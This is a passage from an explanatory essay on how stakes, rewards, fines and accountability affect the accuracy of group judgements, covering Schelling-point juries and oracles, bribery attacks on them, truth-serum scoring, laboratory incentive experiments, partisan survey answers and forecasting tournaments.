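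The cost rises quickly as the answer becomes more obvious. If q is 90%, the same three votes cost $319, and at 99% they cost $3,289. When A is almost certainly right, guessing is almost as accurate as studying, so only a very large reward makes the small gain from studying worth $11. Bueno de Mesquita and Hall point out that informed votes are cheapest when people are most uncertain, which is probably also when they are most useful.

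Their calculation leaves out fines, which would reduce the total payment. A voter's incentive to study depends on the difference in payoff between agreeing and disagreeing with the majority, so a $23 reward with a $4.50 fine works as well as a $27.50 reward. A guesser in the informed group could then expect only $12, so voter 3 would accept $12 too, and the total would fall to $58. This is the best case for slashing in their model, but it assumes that study always gives the right answer. If q is 99%, research that is right 99% of the time gives a voter no advantage over guessing, and no fine can make it worthwhile.

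Neither rewards nor fines remove the other equilibrium, in which both voters guess. If voter 1 expects voter 2 to guess A, finding out the truth won't help voter 1 agree with voter 2, so voter 1 also guesses A, and both collect the full reward without doing the work. Because paying for agreement is an expensive way to get effort, Bueno de Mesquita and Hall advise projects to select better voters by rewarding only people who have contributed before or who lock up their tokens for a long time.

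### Jurors who learn from past verdicts

Caragiannis and Schwartzbach (2022), in *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors*, are more hopeful. The jurors in their model don't care who wins either, but they choose how hard to study the case and may vote against their own conclusion. Studying makes well-informed jurors more likely to be right and misinformed ones more likely to be wrong. Jurors don't know which kind they are, but they can compare their own opinions with past verdicts. A juror who usually disagrees with the majority does best to study the case and then vote against their own conclusion.

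They prove that, whatever the payments, it is an equilibrium for nobody to make any effort. If all the other jurors toss coins, each side is equally likely to win, and nothing in the case file helps a juror predict the winner. They also prove that for every equilibrium that usually produces the right verdict, there is another that produces the wrong one just as often, in which jurors work equally hard but each votes the opposite way.

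Suppose the jurors reach the right equilibrium, in which the payments lead each of them to vote for the truth with the same probability x, which is above one half. If they vote independently, the chance of a wrong verdict from n jurors is at most about e^(−2n(x − ½)²). With x at 60%, this bound is 13.5% for 100 jurors and about 0.03% for 400. As with Condorcet's theorem, the chance of error is much higher if the jurors share a mistake.

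Caragiannis and Schwartzbach simulated 100 jurors over 50 rounds of voting. The jurors began by voting honestly with moderate effort, which gave the well-informed ones an 82% chance of being right. They then responded to how the others had voted. When the reward for voting with the majority was less than about two and a half times the cost of one unit of effort, the verdicts were mostly random. Above that, groups with enough well-informed jurors were usually right, and groups made up mostly of misinformed jurors were usually wrong. Larger payments made the verdicts more consistent, whether right or wrong. Fining the minority produced much the same pattern as only rewarding the majority.

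The jurors' initial effort also mattered, since those who began with little effort kept voting almost at random. When payments were calculated as the smallest that could keep 75% of votes truthful, and about half the jurors were well-informed, the jurors gradually stopped trying. A looser version of the calculation gave good verdicts as long as more than three-quarters were well-informed. Nobody running a real court would know these thresholds in advance, because they depend on how much each juror learns from an hour's work.

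Some designers try to make lazy agreement less profitable. In *ASTRAEA* (2018), by Adler, Berryhill and colleagues, voters put down a small stake before the system randomly assigns them a statement to judge as true or false. Other people, called certifiers, choose a statement and stake a large sum on whether it is true or false. They lose money if the voters disagree with them. Rewards for certifying true and false statements come from separate pools, so people who agree always to say "true" can draw on only one. Random assignment also makes it hard to target a particular statement, provided no voter holds much of the total stake.

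### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

The discussion so far has assumed that nobody outside the vote tries to influence it. In *SchellingCoin*, Buterin considered an attacker who offers a tiny bonus for a false answer, and dismissed the danger as absurd in practice. Less than a year later, *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) discussed a cleverer bribe, devised by Andrew Miller, which the attacker pays only if it fails.

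Suppose 11 jurors judge the roof, which is bad. Each juror gets $5 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. The roofer promises $6 to every juror who votes to approve the roof, but only if the majority rejects it.

| | Juror votes to reject | Juror votes to approve |
|---|---|---|
| Most others reject, no bribe | $5 | $0 |
| Most others approve, no bribe | $0 | $5 |
| Most others reject, bribe on offer | $5 | $6 |
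| Most others approve, bribe on offer | $0 | $5 |

With the bribe on offer, a juror earns more by approving, whatever the others do, even if the juror is sure that the bribe will fail. If all of them reason this way, they approve the roof unanimously and the roofer pays nothing. The roofer only has to convince them that the money is there, for example by locking it in a blockchain program. $30 is enough, because at most five jurors can be in the minority.

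Stakes make this bribe harder. If a juror in the minority also loses a $50 deposit, the promise has to exceed $55, and the roofer must lock up about $280. Paul Sztorc proposed a rule under which minority voters lose more the closer the vote is, up to the whole deposit when it splits almost evenly. An attacker then needs enough capital to cover those deposits, but still gets it all back if the bribe works. Honest jurors would also lose most on difficult cases, where votes are likely to be close.

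Spreading votes among many people may not protect against bribery. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (Newman, 2023) studies miners, who are paid to keep some blockchains running. A small miner's choice barely affects whether an attack succeeds, and most of the harm falls on others, so an attacker can buy that miner's help cheaply. Jurors on a large panel are in a similar position, as are the voters in Downs's theory.

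The attack may still be harder in practice than in theory. Buterin notes that Bitcoin mining has the same weakness and has survived, perhaps because enough people are unselfish. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, suggests that even the plain version of SchellingCoin may be somewhat resistant. One reason to think so is that the other side can bribe jurors too. If the cooperative promises $6 to jurors who vote to reject the roof and lose, jurors do best in the minority, whichever side that is. The result becomes hard to predict, and one of the bribers has to pay unless the vote is unanimous.

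### Secret ballots, appeals and forks

Many designs keep votes secret until everyone has voted. Jurors first submit a scrambled version of their vote that nobody else can read, then later reveal the vote and the random number used to scramble it. This stops jurors from copying earlier votes. It does little against the roofer, who can wait until the votes are public and then pay accordingly. Schuh also points out that, even before the reveal, jurors can prove how they voted by handing over the random number.

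Appeals make a wrong verdict more expensive to maintain. In Schuh's court, the first panel has three jurors, and successive appeals bring in 7, 15 and 31. The court rewards or fines jurors on every panel according to the final ruling, so early jurors have to predict how a later, larger panel will rule. If the losing side keeps appealing, an attacker must win over 2, 4, 8 and then 16 jurors, or 30 in total. In Schuh's example, a juror who votes wrongly forgoes $5 in pay and loses collateral worth perhaps $200, so bribing all 30 takes at least $6,150 in a dispute over $2,000. With a conditional bribe, though, the attacker has to pledge the money but may never spend it.

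Appeals also cost the honest side money. The last appeal requires $315 up front, including a $155 refundable bond, and an attacker may find it cheaper to pay the losing side not to appeal. No one can appeal the last panel's decision, so its members again have to guess what the others will say.

A fork lets the people who use the system decide which answer stands. Buterin (2015), in *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff*, proposes that anyone who thinks a vote went wrong can raise an alarm by staking 50 times the usual reward, or $250 if the reward is $5. The system then splits into two copies, each with its own currency and its own version of the answer. On each copy, those who voted for its answer earn $25 and those who voted against it lose $50. If users abandon the false copy, someone who voted truthfully and raised the alarm gains $275, and telling the truth is the only equilibrium.

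Users therefore have to pay attention and know the answer. Buterin suggests that machines, and people who don't know, could follow the copy whose currency has the higher price. Williams and Peterson (2019), in *Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles*, prefer forks to simple majority rewards because focal points apply when people can't talk or make binding agreements, and blockchain users can do both. In their design, people who answer falsely stop earning fees, which should make their tokens lose value. They prove that truthful answers are an equilibrium if the total gain from a false answer is less than half the value the tokens would lose. If those tokens would become worthless, an oracle that settles $1 million in bets needs tokens worth more than $2 million.

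Fees have to support that value. If token holders expect a 30% annual return and the oracle settles one question a month, bettors must pay about 5% of their stakes. With a 25% return and weekly questions, the fee is about 1%. Outsiders can also make side bets on the oracle's answer without paying fees, which raises the gain from lying but not the value of the tokens. Williams and Peterson think no public oracle can prevent this. Their proof also applies only when all users know the answer and know that the others know it. Most users of a roofing court would have to choose between two copies without having seen the roof.

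### Rewarding answers that are more common than expected

For questions like the roof, some economists don't assume the majority is right. Suppose good and bad work are equally likely beforehand, and each member inspects the roof and reports whether they saw a leak. If the work is bad, 40% of members will see a leak. If it is good, 10% will think they see one. Members who saw a leak are outnumbered in both cases, so if the reward is for agreeing with the majority, they do best not to report it.

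Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction in 2005. It uses each person's report to forecast what somebody else will report, and pays the person according to how accurate the forecast is. A member who saw a leak should think there is an 80% chance that the roof is bad, and therefore a 34% chance that another member saw a leak too. For a member who saw none, that second chance is 22%. The cooperative computes these forecasts itself and scores them with a quadratic rule that pays up to $1. An honest report produces the forecast the member believes, so honesty pays best as long as the others are honest.

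But the cooperative has to know all those probabilities in advance, and the lazy equilibrium still exists. If everybody reports no leak regardless of what they saw, each member collects about 95 cents. Honest members expect 78 cents if they saw a leak and 83 cents if they didn't, so they would all earn more by agreeing to always report no leak.

Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) asks members to supply the missing probabilities. Each member reports what they saw and predicts what share of the others will report a leak. An answer's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its average predicted share. A separate payment rewards accurate predictions. If the roof is bad, 40% report a leak while the average prediction is about 26%, so reporting a leak scores ln(0.40/0.26), or about +0.42, and reporting no leak scores −0.20. If the roof is good, reporting a leak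 scores −0.83 and reporting no leak scores +0.16.

A member who saw a leak can therefore expect 0.17 points for saying so and −0.13 for denying it, even though most members will report no leak. Seeing a leak is evidence that others saw one too, and members who saw none will underestimate how many did. Only 40% reported a leak, so the leak would have lost a majority vote, but that share is far higher than members predicted, which points to a bad roof.

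The serum still needs a large group whose members share the same starting beliefs. It also gives members little reason to do the work unless the payments are large. In this example, inspecting the roof raises a member's expected score from answers by only about 0.07 points, so if an inspection takes $10 worth of a member's time, each point has to be worth about $135 to make inspecting worthwhile. At that rate, a member who honestly reports a leak on a sound roof would lose about $112. If all members give the same answer without looking, and predict that everyone will, they each score zero, which is less than honest members average. But if they all report the opposite of what they saw, and adjust their predictions to match, they earn exactly as much as honest members.

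## Laboratory experiments that pay or fine people for accuracy

In the electricity contracts example, any bet large enough to make members study also improved their forecasts. But real people might work harder for money without getting more answers right. Economists and psychologists have tested this by giving people problems with known answers and varying how much they pay for a right answer.

### A month's income for a right answer

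Most such experiments pay about as much as a few hours' work. *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) offered some students more than a month's income. The experiment recruited 1,236 students in Nairobi, where a research budget goes further. Their median income was about $120 a month. Each student answered two questions with no bonus, then two of a different kind for a bonus of either $1.30 or $130.

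The researchers picked problems that people tend to get wrong in predictable ways. In one, 1% of women who attend a screening have breast cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. Students had to estimate the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer. Most people answer far too high because they ignore how rare the disease is. Among 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, but so do about 95 of the 990 healthy women. The chance is therefore 8 in 103, or 7.8%. An easier version of the problem used counts like these and a diagram.

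In another problem, a friend claims that every even-numbered card in a deck is green on the back. The student sees a 3, an 8, a green card and a brown card, and must turn over only those that could expose a lie. The right choice is the 8 and the brown card, but people often pick the green one. In the easier version, which has the same logic, the student checks for under-age drinkers in a bar.

The Cognitive Reflection Test uses questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, but many people say 10.

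Students worked harder for the large bonus. They spent 39% longer on each question at $130 than at $1.30, or about 72 seconds more. They spent no longer at $1.30 than for nothing. The share of right answers changed much less:

| Problem | No bonus | $1.30 | $130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 34% | 38% | 48% |
| Screening and similar problems, in percentages | 11% | 11% | 8% |
| The same, in counts with a diagram | 25% | 25% | 32% |
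| Cards, numbers and colours | 12% | 19% | 14% |
| Cards, drinkers in a bar | 53% | 59% | 62% |

Raising the bonus from $1.30 to $130 produced a statistically significant improvement only on the Cognitive Reflection Test. A sixth task tested anchoring, the tendency of estimates to move towards an irrelevant number. Students generated a number from their phone number and year of birth, then estimated quantities such as how many minutes sunlight takes to reach Jupiter. Raising the irrelevant number from 20 to 80 raised the average estimate by about 29 with the small bonus and 30 with the large one. Even with the $130 bonus, a month's income, error rates ranged from about 40% to 90%.

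The experiment was large enough to rule out a gain of more than three or four percentage points on the two abstract problems, but an improvement of 14 to 18 points remains possible on the easier versions. Enke and colleagues think that students mostly lacked the right way of looking at a problem, which more effort doesn't supply. Among students with the same bonus, each extra minute was associated with only about one more right answer in a hundred. The Cognitive Reflection Test may be an exception because its tempting answers are easy to check. If the ball cost 10 shillings, the bat would cost 110 and the pair 120, not the 110 given in the problem.

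Specialists expected bonuses to improve performance more than they did. Enke and colleagues showed the results without a bonus to 45 researchers and 23 Harvard students who had studied experimental economics, and offered $100 for the best predictions of the results with bonuses. On average, they expected the small bonus to improve performance by about 25% and the large one to improve it by another 25%. More than half of their predictions fell outside the margin of error around the actual result, and nine in ten of those were too high.

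This is strong evidence against the idea that people reason badly mainly because too little depends on it. But it tests only effort, which is one of the four things a stake might change. The students had no reason to hide what they believed, and all their answers counted equally. They also had to answer. If they could have declined to bet on the screening problem, the unsure ones might have done so, and the remaining answers might have been better even if nobody had thought harder. No student could lose money, since the worst result was to go home without a bonus.

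The problems also differ from the one Downs described. Downs's voters lack facts they could get by spending time, whereas the students in Nairobi had every fact they needed on the screen. A member of the cooperative who has bet on the electricity price can read the contracts or call someone who understands the market, but the experiment gives little reason to expect that they will then interpret the numbers correctly.

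### Where extra effort pays off

Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The effects of financial incentives in experiments*, reviewed 74 studies that varied how much people earned for doing well. The most common result was no change in average performance. They mainly used studies they already knew of and counted results without weighting them by size, so they call the review informal.

Money helped most often when the task rewarded diligence, as in clerical work or remembering things. In one experiment, people learned pairs such as "3-frogs" and later had to supply the noun when they heard the number. They remembered 55% of the nouns worth five cents and 18% of those worth one cent, and their pupils widened slightly more for the five-cent nouns, a sign of effort. In another, people studied a list of 28 checks that an auditor might make. Those who earned ten cents for each item recalled 12.0 items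 on average, against 9.8 for those on a flat fee. Payment can make people search their memories for longer. It made less difference when they only had to recognise the items on a new list, where the group paid per item scored 16.3 and the flat-fee group 15.8, because looking at a list for longer doesn't help much.

In two experiments on company bonds, a prize improved participants' predictions of credit ratings when they had only three financial measures to go on, but lowered accuracy slightly when they also had a score calculated for each bond. Participants with only the measures got 4.64 ratings right on average without a prize, and 5.58 when the best two of 51 participants would each win about $120. Those who also had the score got 6.38 right without the prize and 6.04 with it. The score alone improved accuracy more than the prize alone did.

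Camerer and Hogarth discuss an experiment in which students predicted who would win honours. The students were given a formula that was right 70% of the time and warned that it was hard to beat. Those who were paid for accuracy tended to abandon the formula, and did a little worse than those who were not. This complicates the argument that stakes make people careful, because a staker who works harder may use the extra effort to try to improve a rule that was better left alone. The severity of the penalty may also matter. In a forecasting task with two clues, paid participants did better than unpaid ones when errors were penalised lightly, but worse when errors were penalised heavily, apparently because the paid participants experimented more.

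More often, payment did not change the average but reduced the spread of answers. Camerer and Hogarth suggest that it discourages a few people from answering thoughtlessly. That could help a group that averages its members' estimates, since a few extreme estimates can shift the average a lot. They also found that, in several experiments, practice in one earlier session had about the same effect as at least tripling the pay.

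A later meta-analysis, *Financial Incentives and Performance*, is less favourable to payment. It combines 1,568 estimates from economics and corrects them for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print results that show an effect. After the correction, payment has no effect or a tiny one in field experiments, and a weak positive effect in the laboratory. The estimates cover many kinds of performance, so they don't settle how payment affects judgement in particular, but they make it harder to believe that Enke and colleagues simply chose problems where payment helps unusually little.

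### Performance under pressure

Very high pay may even make people do worse. Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues (2005), in *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes*, asked 87 residents of a rural town in India to play six games, such as repeating a sequence of coloured lights or steering a ball through a maze. The top prize in each game was 4, 40 or 400 rupees (about $8), depending on the player's group. The average person in rural India spent 495 rupees a month, so a player in the 400-rupee group who did very well at all six games would have earned about half a year's spending.

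Players reached the top level in 26% of games when playing for the smallest prize, 22% for the middle prize and 6% for the largest. In one game, they had to fit nine metal pieces into a frame. A quarter of those playing for the smallest prize and a third of those playing for the middle prize solved it within two minutes, but nobody playing for the largest prize did.

Ariely and colleagues then gave 24 students at MIT two simpler tasks, with a maximum reward of either $30 or $300 for each. The students did better for the larger reward when they only had to press two keys alternately, but worse when they had to find two numbers in a grid that added up to 10. In a third experiment, students at the University of Chicago solved an average of 1.16 out of three anagrams when they worked in private, and 0.67 when the rest of the group watched. The pay was the same, so being watched was enough to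 cause the drop.

The students in Nairobi also had about a month's income at stake on a single question, and their results did not get significantly worse. They sat at computers with plenty of time, while the villagers played one at a time with an experimenter, and some of their games were timed. Each group of villagers also had only about 30 people. This kind of pressure seems more dangerous for someone who must decide quickly or in public than for a cooperative member who has a week to bet on next year's electricity price.

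### Taking a bonus away

All the payments described so far were gains. Camerer and Hogarth admitted they didn't know how losing money differs from earning it, because university ethics committees object to experiments that impose losses on participants. Researchers usually get around this by handing out the money first. For example, one worker might receive $25 at the start and give back 25 cents for every task short of 100, while another starts with nothing and earns 25 cents a task. Both end up with $7.50 if they complete 30 tasks. If the first one works harder, a likely reason is loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain.

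In *Do losses trigger deliberative reasoning?*, Carpenter and Munro (2025) applied this to the Cognitive Reflection Test, the one task on which the students in Nairobi had improved. They gave seven questions to 601 people in the United States. One group received $1 plus 25 cents for each right answer. A second group started with $2.75 and lost 25 cents for each wrong answer, so the same score earned the same amount in both groups. A third group received $1 regardless of their answers.

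People who could gain money spent 2.4 seconds longer on each question than those on fixed pay, and people who could lose it spent 5.4 seconds longer. The three-second difference between these two groups is less certain, because a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in seven once the analysis allows for each person having answered seven questions. Carpenter and Munro also found that possible losses reduced tempting wrong answers more than possible gains did, especially among young men. So the threat of a loss may help where the main danger is that people settle for the first answer that comes to mind.

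Other experiments measure how much work people do, and their results conflict. *Bonus versus penalty* (De Quidt, Fallucchi and colleagues, 2017) found no difference between bonus and penalty contracts, whether people knew as they worked that they had reached the target or learned it only at the end. Across 26 experiments that compared equivalent contracts, the loss version raised output by an average of 0.16 standard deviations, a small effect. The average was 0.33 in the laboratory but only 0.02 in the field. The largest effects came from small experiments, which suggests that other small experiments with disappointing results went unpublished. A standard correction for this lowers the laboratory average to 0.02 as well.

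At Georgia State University, 268 students counted the ones in grids of digits under two contracts. They completed 30.2 grids on average when they could lose money and 29.3 when they could earn it. The students then chose a contract for another round, and 66% preferred to earn the money while 22% preferred to risk losing it. Those who preferred to risk a loss accounted for nearly all of the improvement. They had been slower than the others when working for gains, and the threat of loss only helped them catch up.

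Most of these students avoided the contract with losses, and those who accepted it were not the best workers. Willingness to risk a loss can therefore have little to do with ability, which bears on who would come forward if a group asked its members for stakes. But counting digits is a poor guide to forecasting, where people may know whether they are well informed.

Pierce, in *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, describes a much larger field experiment in which the threat of loss backfired. Some of the 294 car dealerships received their sales bonuses in advance and had to return them if they missed their targets. The total incentive was the same, but paying in advance reduced sales by an estimated 5%, or $45 million over four months. Pierce argues that the advance payment gave dealers more reason to game the scheme. People who stake money on a judgement may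 also put effort into influencing how the result is measured.

Of these experiments, only Carpenter and Munro's tested whether people reasoned better. But their participants were losing money that the researchers had just given them, which may feel quite different from losing $50 of their own savings.

### Paying for political facts

Payment can change people's answers without improving their reasoning if they have a reason to say something they don't believe, which they didn't in the experiments on puzzles. Camerer and Hogarth cite an experiment in which 31% of people said they would buy a product such as a juicer or a calculator, but only 9% bought it when they had to pay.

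Political surveys may have the same problem. Democrats and Republicans in the United States often disagree about matters of record, such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president. If people use votes to express loyalty, as Brennan and Lomasky argue, they may use survey answers the same way, even when they know what happened. In that case, a small payment for the right answer should remove much of the disagreement.

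In 2015, John Bullock, Alan Gerber and colleagues reported that small payments for right answers reduced the gap between the answers of the two parties' supporters by more than half. When they also paid a smaller sum for answering "don't know", the gap shrank by about 80%. In the same year, Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna found that paying for accuracy also narrowed the gap in how the two parties' supporters described the economy.

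Paying people for "don't know" as well as for correct answers discourages guessing. Suppose a survey pays $1 for correctly saying whether unemployment rose or fell, and 60 cents for "don't know". Anyone who is less than 60% sure earns more on average by admitting it. Without the 60 cents, the same person would guess, and someone with no idea loses nothing by guessing in favour of their own party. Some of the apparent disagreement between parties may therefore have come from people who didn't know the answer and guessed in their party's favour.

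Critics of this interpretation point out that respondents are paid for matching the researchers' answer, which may differ from what the respondents believe. Suppose a Republican thinks there is a 30% chance that unemployment fell under a Democratic president, but an 80% chance that the researchers count "fell" as correct. Answering "fell" gives the Republican the best chance of earning the dollar. That answer narrows the measured gap between the parties, even though the Republican still thinks unemployment probably didn't fall. Jurors who are rewarded for voting with the majority likewise have a reason to vote for the answer they expect to win, even if they think it is wrong.

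Khanna and Sood (2018) showed people figures from a study on a contested political subject and asked what the figures implied. With a small payment for accuracy, more people acknowledged a conclusion their side disliked, so some of them had understood it all along. But the payment also made people more biased against results they disliked when they judged how credible the study was.

Other tests suggest that how much people pretend depends on the question. Just after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed people unlabelled photographs of the crowds at Trump's inauguration and Barack Obama's first, and asked which showed more people. About 15% of Trump voters picked the visibly smaller crowd, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's voters. That is hard to explain as an honest mistake. Adam Berinsky, however, found little sign that people were pretending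 to believe political rumours, such as the claim that Obama is a Muslim. People who endorsed the rumours mostly kept doing so even when they could gain by rejecting them.

Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar let people look for information before they answered. Even with money at stake, many chose sources that favoured their own side, and a substantial gap between the parties' answers remained. This is a problem for Caplan's suggestion that a bet makes people reconsider, because they may reconsider using the same sources as before.

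Small payments do seem to stop some people from giving answers just to support their side, particularly on questions with an official statistic, but much of the disagreement is sincere. If a group wants its members to stake money, it matters a lot who settles the bets. When both sides accept the official answer, such as the published price of electricity, members can bet on what they think is true. But if one side thinks whoever settles the bet is biased, its members will bet on the ruling they expect, and the odds won't show what they believe.

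### Language models with fictional money

In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (December 2025) tested whether language models forecast better when they bet fictional coins. Three models predicted whether six others had answered each of 100 mathematics and logic questions correctly. In half of the runs, they only answered yes or no. In the other half, they also bet between 1 and 100,000 coins on each prediction at even odds, starting with 1,000,000. After each of the first three rounds of 25 questions, they learned which predictions had been right.

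The models were right 81.5% of the time when they bet and 79.1% when they didn't. With only nine runs of each kind, a difference at least that large would arise about 9% of the time if betting had no effect (p = .089). Accuracy rose from 75% in the first round to 87% in the last when the models bet, and from 79% to 82% when they didn't. The faster improvement with betting was statistically significant.

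Four of the six models answered at least 90% of the questions correctly, and the other two answered 22% and 38% correctly. A forecaster who always predicted that the first four would be right and the other two wrong would have been correct 86% of the time, which is better than the average in either condition. In the betting runs, forecasters may simply have moved towards this rule faster, rather than judging individual questions carefully.

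The size of the bets was more informative. Predictions backed by up to 1,000 coins were right 74% of the time, those backed by 10,001 to 40,000 coins were right 89% of the time, and those backed by more than that were right 99% of the time (168 out of 170). A plain yes or no would have hidden these differences. This weighting effect of a stake can be useful even if staking doesn't make the forecaster more accurate.

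The betting worked partly because the models did not follow the best strategy for their goal, which was to finish with as many coins as possible. At even odds, a model maximises its expected winnings in the first round by putting nearly all its coins on its ten safest predictions, at 100,000 each, and a token amount on the other 140. If the models had done this, their bet sizes would have been almost useless for measuring their confidence in most of their predictions. A squared penalty, like the one in the Brier score, would avoid this problem.

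Todasco also changed several things at once. The betting prompt described the model as an expert gambler, required a number with every prediction and included a running balance. Todasco never asked for a probability without mentioning coins, so the models might have revealed just as much about their confidence if simply asked for one.

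## Experiments on committees and on answering for results or for reasons

The cooperative could also make members answer for their judgements without taking money from them. Psychologists call this accountability, meaning that people expect to have to justify themselves to somebody. Under outcome accountability, the others judge a member only by the result. A member who said the electricity bill would fall by a quarter has to answer to them if it doesn't, and nobody asks where the figure came from. Under process accountability, they look only at how the member reached the forecast. The member has to show that they read the installer's contract and checked how similar buildings had done, and isn't blamed if a careful forecast turns out to be wrong.

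A bet is a strict form of outcome accountability, since the winner keeps the money whether they studied the question or guessed. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) note in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* that most specialists distrust outcome accountability, because earlier experiments linked it to simpler thinking, less attention and worse decisions.

### Good money after bad

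A common complaint is that people who answer for results invest more in choices that are already going badly, a pattern called escalation of commitment. In 1992, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw tested ways to reduce it. Participants who expected to answer for how they made their decisions escalated less, while those who expected to answer for the results tended to escalate more.

This might happen because giving up makes failure certain, while spending more leaves some chance of success. Suppose the cooperative's treasurer talked it into buying a heat pump that doesn't work. A repair costs $20,000 and has a one-in-five chance of success, and a working pump would save $40,000. The repair would return $8,000 on average, for an average loss of $12,000. But if the members judge the treasurer only by whether the pump ends up working, the treasurer has a reason to try the repair anyway. A treasurer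 who answers for the reasoning can show the members these figures and give up on the pump.

A stake can create the same temptation for someone who helps make the decision. Suppose the treasurer bet $50 at even odds that the pump would work. Giving up would lose the full $50, while the repair would cut the expected loss to $30. That $20 saving is less than the treasurer's own share of the waste, which is $60 when split among 200 members. With a stake of more than $150, the treasurer would expect to come out ahead by choosing the repair. A bettor with no say over the repair can't cause this waste.

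Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, describe how intelligence analysts might respond to the same pressure. An analyst who can't back out of a bad forecast may insist that it was basically right and only the timing was off. Others may forecast what their colleagues forecast, reasoning that the agency can't fire them all.

The experimental evidence is weaker than the argument. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to repeat Simonson and Staw's experiment, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021. They copied the original procedure as closely as they could, then tried a stronger version with more people, and found no effect of either kind of accountability. Even Staw's basic finding from 1976, that people escalate when they are personally responsible for the bad result, is in some doubt. *Escalation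 of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021) found no sign of this among 365 participants, who put more money into the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for it.

### When giving reasons helps

In 1996, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared accountability for results with accountability for reasons by having people judge other people's attitudes. They likened accountability for results to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which adds pressure but no guidance. Tetlock and Mellers cite the study as evidence that accountability can improve the calibration of probability estimates. But participants who had to explain their judgements used irrelevant information more often. This is unsurprising, since someone preparing to defend a judgement has a reason to show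 that they overlooked nothing.

In a 1999 review of this research, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that judging people by results usually had bad side effects and that judging them by their reasoning could help on a range of tasks. They also found cases where accountability did nothing or made performance worse. Its effect also depends on whether people know what their audience thinks. Laboratory participants usually know little about this, so they can't simply agree with their audience, but members of a cooperative often know exactly what the chair thinks of solar panels. Tetlock and Mellers warn that accountability may change what people say without changing what they think.

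Later experiments narrowed the case for process accountability. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reported three studies in which process accountability led to better judgements than outcome accountability on relatively simple tasks, but not on more complex ones, where the meaning of one clue depends on the others. Another study's title states its finding: *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*. In *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability*, a 2017 doctoral dissertation, accountability generally didn't improve judgements on politically charged tasks or on tasks where chance played a large part, and sometimes made them worse. Many of the questions that groups argue about are politically charged or depend heavily on chance.

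People can also game either system. Tetlock and Mellers describe division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose each year. The managers produced steady growth by shifting shipment dates and paying early for services, which hurt the company. Forecasters could similarly raise their accuracy scores by choosing easy questions. Process accountability can turn into a ritual in which colleagues approve one another's paperwork.

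### Ten months of forecasting

Chang and colleagues suspected that the design of the earlier experiments had favoured process accountability. Most lasted a single session and used tasks with a known answer and a known good method, so participants had little to learn by trial and error. Chang and colleagues ran a much longer test in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence services. Between August 2014 and June 2015, 1,850 people gave probabilities on up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by June. They could revise their forecasts until each question closed.

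Everyone first took a 90-minute course, which advised them, for example, to look up how often similar events had happened. The researchers randomly assigned each forecaster to answer for accuracy, for reasoning or for both equally. Those who answered for accuracy received Brier scores and a ranking. For those who answered for reasoning, half the score depended on activity, such as how often they updated their forecasts and how many links they included. Outside forecasters determined the other half by rating how useful these participants' written explanations were and how well they applied the course.

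| Forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | How often a comment led its reader to revise a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Reasoning | 0.33 | 10.6% |

Forecasters who answered for their accuracy made the best forecasts, and their advantage over those who answered for their reasoning grew during the season. The difference was smaller between individual forecasters than between group averages. It was only about 0.02 on the Brier score, and it was not statistically significant on a simpler measure of error.

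Readers benefited more from the comments of people who answered for their reasoning. These comments were no more accurate, but they persuaded more readers. When people revised a forecast after reading a comment, the revision improved it 85% of the time, and by about the same amount whichever group the comment came from. A cooperative whose board reads comments before deciding may gain more from this benefit to readers than from slightly better forecasts by the commenters.

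Chang and colleagues think the accuracy group did better because its members were free to experiment and keep whatever worked. Another possible explanation is that the group saw its errors sooner. It received a score whenever a question closed, about three times a month, while the reasoning group learned the outcomes but didn't get detailed accuracy scores until the season ended. A group could arrange prompt feedback without holding anyone accountable.

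In a separate comparison, forecasters who answered to nobody scored 0.41, far worse than the 0.28 of a group that answered for accuracy. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the groups were poorly matched. The first had no training or feedback, although training made little difference in another part of the study. Forecasters in the accuracy group risked only a poor score and a low ranking, so if accountability caused even part of the gap, a group can get some of the benefit of a stake without taking deposits.

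### A personal reason to vote one way

Committee members may have to answer for their own votes. An expert on a drug panel may fear blame for approving a medicine that turns out to be dangerous, even if the panel made a sensible choice. In *The Value of Consensus*, Breitmoser and Valasek (2017) tested how such pressures affect a committee under different voting rules.

In Berlin, 186 people played 50 rounds in groups of three, with new groups each round. The computer picked red or blue as the right colour, with equal probability, and privately showed each member a colour that was right 60% of the time. Members told one another which colour they had seen, truthfully or not, and then voted. In one version, every member earned 40 points if the group picked the right colour. Each member also earned 10 points for voting red, whatever the right colour was and whatever the group chose. A point was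 worth one euro cent.

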